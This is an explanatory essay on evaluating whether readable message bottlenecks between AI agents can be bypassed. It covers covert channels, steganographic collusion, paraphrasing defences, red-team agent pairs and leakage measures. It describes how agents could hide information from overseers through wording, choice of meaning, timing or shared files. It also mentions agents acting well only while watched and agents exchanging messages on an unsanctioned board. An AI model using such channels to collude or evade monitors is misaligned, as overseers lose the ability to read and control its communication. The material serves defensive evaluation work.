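# Testing a communication bottleneck between AI agents with pairs trained to bypass it

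## What a communication bottleneck is and how information can get around it

A communication bottleneck restricts a system of AI agents so that the permitted message is the only intended path for information between two of them. The agents are usually large language models, which produce text one word fragment (a token) at a time and can also run code or call other software. When the message is ordinary prose, a person or a monitoring program can read it, but the receiving agent may use information that such a reader would not find there. Evaluators can test for this by building a pair of agents designed to get information past the restriction.

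### Why designers join agents by readable messages

Designers use several agents mainly to divide up work. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes layouts in which a planner guides a solver, sometimes with a refiner working on the plan in between, and others in which several expert agents send messages to one summariser. Along each connection, the sender writes a message and the system places it in the receiver's prompt, which is the text the receiver reads before it acts.

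Text carries much less information between two neural networks than their hidden states could. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a network computes internally at each step, and *Beyond tokens* (2026) estimates that it holds about 40,000 bits, compared with about 15 for one token of text. Passing hidden states directly could make the agents faster or more capable, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that relying on readable reasoning may reduce performance. The advantage of text is that people can read it. *Beyond tokens* reports that, in practice, agents use text where people need to oversee the result and hidden states for intermediate signals between agents. An overseer who also wants to see the intermediate signals has to insist on text for them.

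Besides a transcript, the overseer gains a limit on how long a chain of reasoning can stay hidden. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computing steps that a system can perform without passing through something a person can interpret. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write a token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, the paper calculates an upper limit of 11,662 steps, so a longer chain of reasoning has to go through the written text.

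Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* extends the depth measure to groups of agents. If the agents communicate in text, the group's depth is no greater than that of one model producing one token. If they exchange hidden states, the longest chain of those states determines the depth, and that chain can run through many agents. So if the messages are text, a plan that requires long serial reasoning should leave traces in them.

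Separating the agents may also make it harder for any one of them to conceal its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers a model that reasons in a form people cannot read and a different model that translates the reasoning for them. It is then harder for the first model to hide what it is doing, unless it deceives the translator or the two collude. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that deliberation in such systems happens across many agents and handoffs, so no single log contains all of it. Anyone reconstructing a decision depends heavily on the messages between agents.

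All of this assumes that a message means the same to the receiver as it does to a human reader, which the structural definitions do not guarantee. Redwood Research counts a model's text output as an interpretable bottleneck based on how developers built and trained the model, even if later training makes the text illegible in practice. This is useful because a developer can settle the classification before training begins, but it does not establish how the finished agents use the text.

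### A four-value example

Suppose a sender receives a news article and, separately, one of the values north, south, east or west, each equally likely. Its task is to write a short report on the article. The value is unrelated to the article, so the report should not depend on the value. A receiver reads the report and guesses the value. If the report contains no information about the value, the receiver will be right 25% of the time.

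The value is the *payload*, information that only the sender knows. The evaluator measures whether it reaches the receiver. The *sanctioned content* is what the message is allowed to say, as a reader without private knowledge would understand it. Here, this is the facts about the article. *Bypass* is information that reaches the receiver and affects its actions without being part of the sanctioned content. If the receiver guesses correctly in 60% of a long run of trials, and the evaluator has ruled out ordinary errors in the set-up, bypass has occurred.

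The definition requires an effect on the receiver, because a message can contain information that the receiver doesn't use. For this reason, *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) measures whether a message encodes something about the sender separately from whether changing the message changes what the receiver does. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a message in French may be full of information and still be worthless to a reader who knows only English. A report that bears traces of the value is harmless in this sense as long as the receiver cannot exploit them, but a different receiver might be able to.

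### Routes around the bottleneck

The problem is older than language models. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program that handles a customer's confidential data from leaking it to the program's owner. The owner must receive a copy of the customer's bill, and the exact amount could convey some of the data. Schroeder de Witt (2026) recounts in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that Lampson concluded a guarantee against leaks must cover every such covert channel as well as the approved interface. Lampson suspected that this would often be impossible even in moderately complicated systems. If designers could not remove a channel, he advised them to reduce its capacity as far as the system's usefulness allows.

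For agents that exchange prose, it helps to group the possible routes by where the information sits.

A sender can convey extra information through its choice of wording, because many different sentences make the same statement. Someone reading for content has little reason to notice which one the sender picked. In *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, Denamganaï (2026) ran 50 simulated markets with language models as traders. In 20 of them, the wording of one seller's remarks signalled a price move to a partner who knew how to read it. A monitoring model that saw only that seller's messages flagged none of the 50. The experiment tested how visible such a signal is, but because the experimenter had scripted the remarks, it didn't test whether an agent would invent one.

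A sender can get information around a bottleneck by choosing among permitted meanings, because most tasks allow more than one acceptable report. For example, a sender summarising an article decides which facts to mention, and each possible selection can be true and on topic. The overseer sees what the sender chose but cannot tell from the report why.

Agents can pass information through the timing, order and length of their messages, apart from what the text says. An overseer who keeps only the text has no record of the timing.

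Two agents may have access to **the same resources**, such as files, a database, a website or a software tool. They can then pass information through these resources while the message between them stays innocent. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack on the company Hugging Face and found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

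### Bits, mutual information and data processing

A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a question with two equally likely answers. The payload in the example is 2 bits because identifying one of four equally likely values takes two such questions. The first asks whether the value is one of north and south or one of east and west, and the second asks which of the remaining two it is. In general, the uncertainty in a value V, called its entropy, is H(V) = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Four possibilities with probability one quarter each give 2 bits.

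Mutual information measures how far that uncertainty falls, on average, after someone sees the message M. It is I(V;M) = H(V) − H(V|M), where H(V|M) is the remaining uncertainty. If the message is independent of the value V, the mutual information is 0 bits and the best guess is right 25% of the time. A message that reveals only whether the value lies on the north–south or the east–west axis supplies 1 bit, and the best guess is then right half the time. A message that identifies the value supplies 2 bits. Real signals are noisier, and the same number of bits can correspond to different accuracies, so converting between the two needs care.

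Two bits is very little for prose to carry. At 15 bits per token, a 100-token report can carry at most 1,500 bits. Sensible prose can carry much less, since most strings of tokens are gibberish, but shortening the report will not by itself exclude so small a payload. Leakage can also accumulate across reports. Schroeder de Witt gives the classical limit on total leakage as the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages, so at a tenth of a bit per report, 20 reports could carry the whole payload. He adds that a small total may still do serious harm, since a single bit can disclose whether a person is likely to default on a loan.

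By the data-processing inequality, if the receiver's guess G depends on the value V only through the message M, then I(V;G) ≤ I(V;M). Processing the message can preserve or lose information about the value, but cannot add any. When the report reveals only the axis, no receiver can average better than 50%.

The inequality holds only if the message is the receiver's sole source of information about the value. If a shared file also contains the value, the contents of the report no longer limit the receiver's accuracy. If sender and receiver have agreed in advance on a convention for reading the report, the evaluator has to calculate the mutual information given that convention, because a report that is uninformative to an outsider can be fully informative to the partner.

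### What a meaning-preserving rewriter can remove

One defence is to put a rewriter between the agents, typically another language model that paraphrases each message before the receiver sees it. Denamganaï defines an ideal paraphraser by three properties: its output has the same meaning as the original in context, it depends on the original only through that meaning, and it never sees the payload. The value, message, meaning and rewritten message then form a chain, V → M → S → R, where S stands for the meaning. Applying the data-processing inequality along the chain gives

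I(V;R) ≤ I(V;S) ≤ I(V;M).

The rewriter destroys any information about the value that M carries beyond what S carries, because that information was in the wording. The information in S can survive, since the rewriter's task is to preserve S, but it cannot exceed H(S), the entropy of the meaning. (If the context varies between trials, each of these quantities is conditional on the context.) Motwani and colleagues had already stated this limit, as a theorem about paraphrasing, in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024).

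In the four-value example, if the instructions permit only one meaning for the report, H(S) is 0 and an ideal rewriter brings the receiver's accuracy back to 25%. If they allow two different summaries, the choice between them can carry 1 bit and could raise the accuracy to 50%. With four acceptable summaries, the choice can carry the full 2 bits, which an ideal rewriter would pass on intact. These figures are maximums, and a sender that chooses its summary without regard to the value transmits nothing through that choice.

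Effects on the other routes vary:

| Route | Effect of an ideal rewriter |
|---|---|
| Wording | Removes the information |
| Choice among permitted meanings | Leaves it intact, up to the entropy of the meaning |
| Length of the text | Removes it, except where length follows from meaning; a real paraphrase often tracks the length of the original |
| Timing and order of messages | No effect, unless the system also releases messages on a fixed schedule |
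| Shared resources | No effect |

Actual rewriters sometimes leave the hidden signal in place and sometimes change the meaning. In Denamganaï's experiments, 4 of an early batch of 80 paraphrases kept the signalling feature, and a judging model marked 9 of a later batch of 160 as having altered the meaning. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) found that paraphrasing almost always cut hidden information to below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That result is weak evidence about current models, because it used GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser and covered only the encoding methods they tried. The reduction also helps mainly when the secret is long, since just under 2 bits would cover nearly all of the payload in the four-value example. Paraphrasing also lowered performance by 8% on a benchmark of open-ended instructions, though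 hardly at all on mathematics problems.

A more aggressive rewriter can remove more hidden information. An appendix to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a hypothetical one that replaces anything without a clear human interpretation, such as a 20-digit number that does not follow from the context, with random material. According to the appendix, developers could still train a model to put arbitrary data into the meaning of a text. The data would survive paraphrase, although the text would have no natural connection with the model's reasoning. To prevent this, a designer has to restrict what the sender may say, for example with a fixed form, but then the receiver also gets less of the information it legitimately needs.

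### Why watching the agents is not enough

An evaluator could observe *ordinary agents*, which are trained for their tasks and not rewarded specifically for bypassing the bottleneck. Suppose the receiver guesses correctly 25% of the time over thousands of reports. The agents may be unable to pass the value across, or they may be able to but have had no reason to, and the results fit both explanations equally well.

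Agents can later acquire a reason to get around the bottleneck. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring may push agents towards secret codes if the overseer's constraints conflict with their objectives. A new task or a change in what training rewards could have the same effect. Reading the logs more closely does not reliably reveal these codes. Classical methods for finding hidden messages compare a suspect text with a known distribution of innocent ones. Anwar and colleagues argue that, for the written reasoning of language models, collecting innocent examples would require already knowing which texts are innocent.

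Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly ask what would justify treating a model's written reasoning as interpretable. They accept evaluations in which an observer uses the text to answer questions about the model's reasoning, but they consider stress tests that look for unanswerable questions to be stronger evidence. An evaluator can stress-test a bottleneck with a *red-team pair*, a sender and a receiver prompted or trained to bypass it. In the four-value example, the evaluator rewards both agents whenever the receiver guesses correctly. If accuracy then rises from 25% to 70%, the bottleneck lets through information that the ordinary agents had no reason to send.

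*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes a difficulty with using fine-tuning to measure what models can do without written reasoning, and the same difficulty applies to trained pairs. Heavy fine-tuning may teach a model new abilities, while too little may leave it performing below its existing ability. The rate that a trained pair reaches might therefore be an upper bound on what ordinary agents could do, but using it as one requires a separate argument.

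## Stating the claim: which routes, which agents and how much leakage is tolerable

The claim that a bottleneck is robust is too vague to test. If a red-team pair gets a value past it, the designers could reply that their own agents were trained differently, that the value went through a shared file outside the bottleneck, or that the leak is too small to do harm. To rule out these replies, the evaluator has to specify before the test which agents and routes the claim covers, what information must not get through, how long the agents interact, and how much leakage counts as failure.

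### The parts of a testable claim

For the four-value example, in which a report must not reveal a compass direction, a claim could have these parts:

| Part | Entry for the four-value example |
|---|---|
| Agents | Named versions of two models, with their usual prompts and only their ordinary task training |
| Routes | The text of the report; the agents share no files, tools or memory, and the system releases reports on a fixed schedule |
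| Payload | One of four equally likely values, which only the sender knows |
| Period | One report of at most 100 tokens for each new value |
| Tolerance | The receiver guesses correctly at most 30% of the time |

The *bypass rate* is how much better the receiver recovers the payload than it would from sanctioned content alone, measured in accuracy points or bits per message. The *tolerance* is the bypass rate above which the bottleneck counts as failed. Here the tolerance is 5 points. A receiver that learns nothing is right 25% of the time, so the claim is false if the receiver's long-run accuracy is above 30%.

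The entry for agents determines what evidence can refute the claim. In the table, this entry is narrow because it covers only two particular models with ordinary training. A broader claim would be that the *best achievable rate*, the highest bypass rate that any pair with the same access and resources could reach, is at most 30%. A red-team pair that reaches 40% refutes the broad claim, but the narrow one might still be true if ordinary agents never learn to do the same. However, the narrow claim no longer applies once the designers replace a model, so a team that updates its models every few months will usually want the broad one.

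The evaluator should also record whether the two agents run on the same underlying model and whether they could have agreed on a convention in advance.

### Listing the routes

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) began with the rule that a confined program may not call any other program, which would be enough to prevent leaks. He rejected it as impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. He therefore had to list the channels one by one, some of which are easy to overlook. For example, a program that can only read certain files could still signal to someone who can write to them. Since no such list is sure to be complete, a claim should be limited to the routes it names.

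The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes a table that is a useful format for the list. It has a row for each operation that programs can request from the operating system and a column for each variable they share. Each cell records whether the operation can change the variable, observe it or both. If one operation can change a variable and another can observe the change, a sender and receiver may have a channel.

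Some of these channels are only theoretical. In Secure Xenix, a version of Unix, starting a new process alters the table of open files, but a sender could not use the change as a signal. The Center kept such cases in its own table and marked them with lower-case letters, so later readers can see that the analysts had considered them.

The same format works for agents:

| Resource | Can the sender change it? | Can the receiver observe it? | What to do |
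|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the report | Yes | Yes | Test it |
| Arrival time | Yes | Yes, if it has a clock | Release reports on a fixed schedule |
| Shared database | Perhaps, through its queries | Perhaps, through logs or delays | Give each agent its own copy |
| Error messages from tools | Perhaps | Yes | Check whether one agent can cause another's errors |
| Receiver's memory of earlier tasks | Yes, through earlier reports | Yes | Clear it after each report |

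The Center required the search to be documented so that independent evaluators could repeat it. It also recommended examining the source code, because a high-level description of a system can leave channels out. For agents, the relevant code is whatever passes messages, retries failed calls and stores logs, and a diagram of agents joined by arrows will omit most of it.

Agents can also use several routes at once. The Center approximated the combined rate of parallel channels by adding their separate rates, although the official rules did not require this. The tolerance should likewise apply to the total, since two routes each just below the tolerance could together exceed it.

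### Official limits on covert channels

The US Department of Defense published its criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book, in 1983 and adopted them as a standard in 1985. In the higher security classes, developers had to measure or estimate the maximum bandwidth, in bits per second, of every covert channel they identified.

A chapter of the Orange Book, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, sets out three thresholds:

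- Above 100 bits per second, a channel's bandwidth is high. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak data as fast as a common device could output it.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Every system of this kind had some slow channels deep in its design, and removing them could be very expensive.
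- Above 0.1 bits per second, administrators should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible. Auditing would let them find and correct serious leaks without slowing the system down.

These figures reflect the hardware and costs of the time. The National Computer Security Center acknowledged in 1993 that no specific policy justified the two lower figures, and that suitable limits depended on the system's purpose.

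The current US control on covert channels, SC-31 in the security catalogue of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lets each organisation set its own limit on leakage. CSF Tools' *SC-31* reproduces the text. An organisation that adopts the control must identify possible covert channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. It specifies whether the analysis covers storage channels (one program writes something that another reads), timing channels (one program affects how quickly another gets a response) or both. Optional enhancements call for testing which channels are exploitable, reducing their bandwidth to a value the organisation chooses, and measuring it in the system's real operating environment. None of NIST's default baselines includes SC-31, not even the one for high-impact systems, so few organisations are likely to do this work without a particular reason.

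### How Millen's method calculates a maximum rate

For the strictest security class, the Center recommended a method that Jonathan Millen had published in 1989. It works by counting the different sequences of signals that a sender could complete in a time t. If there are N(t) of them, choosing one conveys log₂ N(t) bits. The capacity is the rate in the long run:

C = lim log₂ N(t) / t, as t goes to infinity.

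The counting takes some care because the duration of a signal can depend on the one before it. Most of the channels that mattered in practice had two states, such as a table being full or not full. Let a be the time for a signal that leaves the channel in state 0, and d the time for one that leaves it in state 1. Let c be the time for a signal that moves it from 0 to 1, and b the time for the reverse. Each sequence begins with one of two signals and continues with a shorter sequence, so

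N₀(t) = N₀(t − a) + N₁(t − c)

N₁(t) = N₀(t − b) + N₁(t − d),

where the subscript gives the starting state. Over long periods both counts grow in proportion to xᵗ for some number x. Substituting this into the two equations and eliminating the constants leaves

(1 − x⁻ᵃ)(1 − x⁻ᵈ) = x⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁾.

The largest solution gives the capacity, C = log₂ x.

The Center applied the method to two channels in Secure Xenix on an IBM personal computer. One used a table of file records, which could be full or not full. The other used a directory, which could be empty or not empty. With times in milliseconds, the results are:

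| Channel | a | d | b + c | x | Printed capacity | Recalculated capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-record table | 18 | 18.2 | 48.4 | 1.03356 | 47.63 bits/s | 47.6 bits/s |
| Directory | 3,026 | 446 | 3,524 | 1.00051598 | 0.512 bits/s | 0.744 bits/s |

The guide contains an error in each example. For the first channel, it prints x as 1.003356, which has an extra zero, but gives the right capacity. For the second, x is right but the capacity should be 0.744 bits per second, not 0.512. The Center's simpler method also shows that 0.512 is too low. It divides one bit by the average duration of the four possible signals, which is 1,749 milliseconds for the directory, and gives 0.572 bits per second. A sender could reach that rate by using all four signals equally often, so the capacity must be at least that high.

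For the file-record table, the simpler method gives 47.28 bits per second, almost the same as Millen's. The gap is wider for the directory because one kind of signal takes about three seconds and the other less than half a second. A sender that favours the quick signals sends more information than one that uses both equally, so an evaluator who assumes a simple code may underestimate what a capable pair could send.

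Several assumptions raise the figures. The Center assumed that the channel had no noise and that no other processes were running. Other processes could reduce a channel's bandwidth by up to about 75%, but they might not be present. The Center also treated the sender and receiver's synchronisation time as negligible, since they agree their method privately and an analyst cannot predict it. The figures therefore show the rate a channel could support in the best conditions for the sender, and an actual leak may be much slower.

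Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) gives a small example of why noise is an unreliable defence. Several users share a switch that each can flip, and the receiver sees only its final position. If the other users flip it an even number of times with probability q, the sender can convey 1 − H(q) bits per observation, where H(q) is the entropy of a two-way choice with that probability. The capacity is zero when q is one half, but it rises to one bit if the receiver knows what the other users did and can correct for their flips. Unrelated messages in an agent system likewise offer protection only if the receiver can't work out their effect, so a cautious evaluator tests the pair without them.

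### Why bits per second suits agents badly

The thresholds in bits per second do not carry over well to agents. Suppose the sender in the four-value example writes one report a minute and the receiver always recovers the value. The rate is 2 bits in 60 seconds, or about 0.03 bits per second. That is below even the Orange Book's threshold for auditing, although the bottleneck has failed completely. Faster hardware would raise the rate and a queue would lower it, but each report would still reveal 2 bits.

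Millen's 1987 paper uses a better unit for capacity, bits per trial, where a trial ends each time the receiver gets an output. For agents, that output is normally a message. Converting to bits per second requires knowing how often trials happen, which depends on the deployment.

Long-run capacity is also a poor guide to short leaks. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang (1994) describe a channel that sends one bit without error per use, but each use takes twice as long as the last (1 tick, then 2, 4, 8 and so on). Its capacity is zero because the long-run rate falls towards zero, yet it delivers 4 bits in the first 15 ticks, twice the payload in the four-value example. They also mention a channel that has zero capacity even though it sends 100 bits in its first tick, because it sends only noise afterwards.

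A proposed "small message criterion" specifies what length of message may leak, in what time and with what accuracy. Similarly, *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* distinguishes between systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information escapes and systems that fail only if information leaks continuously and fast enough. Many agent systems are of the first kind, because one task may involve only a few messages and the secret may be short.

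### Setting the tolerance from the smallest harmful payload

Two examples from the National Computer Security Center show how much a suitable limit on leakage depends on the secret. The first system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about 2 million bits. A channel of 10,000 bits per second would take around 200 seconds to leak one image, and would leak less than 0.2% of the collection in an hour. The Center considered that threat negligible. The second system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for about 8 hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second would leak a key in less than 11 minutes. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second, at which a key would take at least 8 hours to leak.

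The calculation for the keys carries over to agents, with messages in place of seconds. The evaluator identifies the smallest payload that would do harm, decides how much of it may leak in total, and divides by the number of messages sent while it remains useful. How long the secret lasts determines the unit:

- If each message has a new secret, set the tolerance per message.
- If the secret lasts for one task, such as a client's highest acceptable price in a negotiation, set it per task.
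- If the secret lasts as long as the system does, such as a password, set it for the whole deployment.

If two agents exchange 200 messages during the life of a 64-bit key, a leak of 0.32 bits per message could reveal the whole key. A slightly lower rate would also be unsafe, because someone who has 44 of the bits needs to try only about a million possibilities for the other 20. If the key's owner wants at least 56 bits to stay unknown, the messages can leak at most 8 bits in total, or 0.04 bits per message.

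An average can hide a rare but complete leak. A pair that passes on the whole key in one deployment out of 100, and nothing in the others, leaks only about 0.64 bits per deployment on average, well within the allowance of 8 bits. The evaluator should also limit how often the receiver may recover the entire payload. Moskowitz and Kang's criterion includes accuracy for a similar reason.

One bit is enough to do harm when the receiver already has a plan and only needs to know whether to carry it out. For example, a trading agent may only need to know whether its partner is about to raise prices, and an agent that behaves well under supervision may only need to know whether anyone is watching. A single bit can also be harmful in itself, as in Schroeder de Witt's loan example.

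For a one-bit payload with two equally likely values, accuracy is easier to interpret than bits. A receiver that is right 55% of the time, whichever value the sender has, gets only about 0.007 bits from each message. That leakage may be trivial if the value changes with every message. But if the value stays the same for 101 messages and the errors are independent, a receiver that goes with the majority of its guesses will be right about 84% of the time. To keep the final accuracy below 60% in that case, an evaluator has to set a per-message accuracy limit well below 55%.

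A statistical test needs a tolerance above zero, because no finite number of trials can rule out a very small leak. Only the design of the bottleneck can guarantee zero leakage.

### Ceilings from the message format

For some designs, an evaluator can calculate a limit without building a red-team pair. Suppose the sender may send only a form with 20 fields, and each field has four options. There are 4²⁰ possible forms, so the choice of form can carry at most

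log₂ 4²⁰ = 20 × 2 = 40 bits.

If the fields have different numbers of options, the ceiling on the rate through the form is the sum of log₂ k over all the fields, where k is the number of options in each. This ceiling applies to any pair of agents, whatever their training or prior agreements. Lampson reasoned similarly about the bill that a program's owner receives, and estimated that a suitably restricted format would cut the possible leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

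If the ceiling is below the tolerance for the whole period, it is enough to establish the claim. One form can carry at most 40 bits, so it cannot convey a random 64-bit key. Even if every field carried information about the key, the receiver would have at most a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of guessing it, or about one in 17 million. Two forms can carry 80 bits, so the ceiling no longer protects the key after the second form.

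The calculation has to include every choice the sender has. If the sender can leave a field blank, each field has five options and the ceiling rises to 46.4 bits. If it can also choose in which second of a minute to send the form, and the receiver can see the time, the ceiling rises by another 5.9 bits.

Designers can lower the ceiling by taking choices away from the sender. Lampson suggested letting the customer determine the bill, perhaps by calculating it from a published specification, so that the program could not put information into it. Similarly, if ordinary software fills in 15 of the 20 fields directly from the article, the sender controls only 5 and the ceiling drops to 10 bits. Designers then have to be sure that the sender cannot influence the software.

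Even a very restrictive form may allow too much leakage when the payload is small. In the four-value example, the payload is 2 bits, so a 10-bit ceiling doesn't restrict it. Limiting the sender to yes or no would lower the ceiling to 1 bit, but the receiver could still be right half the time, which exceeds the example's 30% tolerance.

With free text, the ceiling is usually far too high to be useful. For a 100-token report it is 1,500 bits, while the tolerance for the encryption key is 0.04 bits per message. The true limit for sensible prose is lower, but the evaluator can't tell how much lower from the format alone and has to measure how much a pair can leak. If a message combines fixed fields with a free-text comment, the ceiling on the fields still holds, and the evaluator can add it to an estimate for the comment.

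## Measuring what crosses and ruling out false readings

In the four-value example, the claim fails if the receiver's long-run accuracy is above 30%. From the number of correct guesses alone, however, the evaluator cannot tell how much information each report carries, whether a better receiver would get more from the same reports, or even whether the value came through the report.

### Converting accuracy into bits

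Suppose the four values are equally likely and the receiver's errors fall evenly on the three wrong values. If the receiver is right with probability a, its guess G supplies

I(V;G) = 2 − H(a) − (1 − a) log₂ 3 bits

about the value V. The 2 is the uncertainty before the report arrives. H(a), the entropy of a two-way choice with probability a, is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The last term is the uncertainty about which other value is the true one when the guess is wrong.

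| Accuracy | Bits per message |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.009 |
| 40% | 0.08 |
| 60% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 0.96 |
| 95% | 1.63 |
| 100% | 2 |

When accuracy is close to chance, the number of bits per message grows roughly with the square of the gain over chance, so a small gain yields very few bits per message, but they add up over many messages. At 30% accuracy, 1,000 independent messages, each with a new value, give the receiver about 9 bits in total, although it learns almost nothing about any single value. If the value never changes and the errors are independent, the most frequent of the 1,000 guesses will be right more than 99% of the time. Tolerating 30% accuracy is therefore reasonable only if the sender gets a new value for every report, as in the example.

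Errors are often uneven. A receiver that learns only the axis gets 1 bit and is right 50% of the time, but the same accuracy with evenly spread errors corresponds to only 0.21 bits. Fano's inequality implies that, for equally likely values, the formula gives the smallest amount of information consistent with a given accuracy, so an evaluator can use it as a lower bound without checking how the errors are distributed.

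Accuracy can also hide a leak completely. A receiver that always answers with the opposite compass direction scores 0%, yet anyone who knows this can work out the correct value from its answer. The evaluator should therefore keep the full table of true values against the receiver's guesses as well as the score.

Calculating bits directly from that table tends to give too high a figure, because chance patterns in a limited sample look like information. Even if nothing leaks, a four-by-four table from 1,000 trials will show about 0.0065 bits on average, which is not far below the 0.009 bits of a real leak at 30% accuracy. Zhang and Emu handle a similar problem by shuffling the labels among the messages and repeating the calculation, which shows how many bits chance alone produces.

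### What an ideal receiver could recover

The pair's accuracy depends on both agents. A sender may put the value into its reports reliably while the receiver fails to find it. To separate the two, the evaluator can compare the pair's actual accuracy with the best accuracy of an ideal receiver, which knows how often the sender writes each possible report for each value. On seeing a report m, the ideal receiver picks the value most likely to have produced it. Its accuracy is

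Σₘ maxᵥ p(v) p(m|v),

where p(v) is the probability of the value v and p(m|v) is the probability that the sender writes m when it has that value.

Geoffrey Smith, who studied leaks from computer programs, called this probability the vulnerability of the secret to one guess. *Low-Complexity Dynamic Directional Modulation* (2023), a paper on secure radio transmission, sets out the worst-case assumption behind it, which is that the eavesdropper knows how likely each secret is and how the channel turns secrets into outputs.

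Suppose the sender has four kinds of report, one for each value. It writes the matching kind 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. An ideal receiver will be right 70% of the time. If the pair's own receiver is right only 40% of the time, the 30-point gap comes from information that the sender supplied and the receiver missed. The 40% figure is the relevant one for a claim about these two agents, but an evaluator estimating the best achievable rate has to put it at 70% or higher, since a better receiver could reach 70% without any change to the sender.

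Smith preferred the one-guess measure because mutual information describes many uses of a channel. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) summarises his objection that someone trying to learn a secret may see only one or a few outputs.

Mutual information and the chance of guessing a secret in one try can rank leaks in opposite orders. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) compares two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret in an eighth of its runs and almost nothing in the rest, which comes to about 8.2 bits of mutual information. The second always reveals the last 9 bits, so it leaks more by mutual information. But someone with a single guess finds the secret more than an eighth of the time with the first program and has only a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance with the second.

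Researchers also express one-guess accuracy in bits, which can cause confusion. Min-entropy leakage, one of the measures in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016), is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of guessing correctly with the message to the chance without it. For a receiver that guesses correctly 30% of the time with the message and 25% without it, the leakage is log₂(0.30/0.25), or 0.26 bits, almost 30 times the Shannon figure for the same receiver. An evaluator who reports bits should state which measure they used.

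A generalisation called g-leakage gives credit for guesses that are only partly right. It suits a payload such as a client's highest acceptable price, where a guess within a few per cent could be as damaging as the exact figure.

### Telling a weak sender from a weak receiver

An evaluator can't list every possible free-text report, so they have to approximate the ideal receiver. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) did this with a program that was given each secret message and checked whether the text contained it. Separately, a language model tried to recover the message from the same text. Among 7,200 texts, the program found 168 messages that the model had missed. An evaluator who checked only whether the model recovered each message would have counted these as failures without knowing that the sender had put the message in the text.

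The choice of receiver can greatly change the result. When Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts, one recovered 157 messages, another 19 and the third 1. A low bypass rate with one receiver is therefore weak evidence that the reports contain little hidden information.

A correct answer can also mislead, because the receiver may have filled in missing parts of the message from its knowledge of the language. Tailor and colleagues edited 58 texts so that the hidden message differed by one character, and one model still answered with the original message in 44 cases. It gave the edited message in 4 cases and something else in 10. When they replaced the whole message, the same model gave the new one in 48 of 49 cases. A plausible explanation is that the model corrected misspellings, since the messages were short English phrases and many of the small edits misspelled a word.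 An evaluator can prevent this by drawing the message at random from equally plausible values, so that the receiver's knowledge of the language doesn't help it fill in what is missing.

The checking program could also miss messages. After Tailor and colleagues widened the range of patterns it could recognise, the share of one model's texts with a verified message rose from 42.8% to 71.0% for the same texts. Even then, 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries remained unexplained. A program of this kind can show that a text contains a message, but not that it contains none.

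### Usable information and the steganographic gap

An ideal receiver has unlimited computing power, so it can extract information that no real agent could use, such as the contents of an encrypted report.

Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a set F of prediction rules that a reader is able to use. Each rule assigns a probability to every possible value and receives a penalty of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. H_F(V) is the lowest average penalty that any rule in F can achieve without the message, and H_F(V|M) is the lowest with it. The usable information is the reduction:

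I_F(M → V) = H_F(V) − H_F(V|M).

If F contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes. If F is smaller, the value is normally lower.

*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing a text can increase the usable information in it by making existing information easier to use, without creating any. Usable information therefore does not obey the data-processing inequality. A rewriter placed between two agents could accidentally help a weak receiver, for example by rewording an awkward report so that the receiver reads it more reliably. Evaluators should measure accuracy with the rewriter in place instead of assuming that it can only reduce the leak.

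Anwar and colleagues build on this idea to compare two readers of the same message. The receiver may share a private convention with the sender. The *sentinel* is a trusted agent with similar abilities that does not know the convention. In place of the penalty, the evaluator can choose any score, such as accuracy. Each reader's usable information is then its best average score with the message minus its best average score without it, and the steganographic gap is

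Δ = I_rec(M → V) − I_sen(M → V),

where "rec" stands for the receiver and "sen" for the sentinel. Dividing the gap by I_rec gives a normalised version with a maximum of 1.

In the four-value example, the receiver and the sentinel are each right 25% of the time without a report. If the report raises the receiver to 60% and the sentinel to 30%, their gains are 35 and 5 points, a gap of 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 30/35, or 0.86, which means the sentinel can't use about 86% of what the receiver can.

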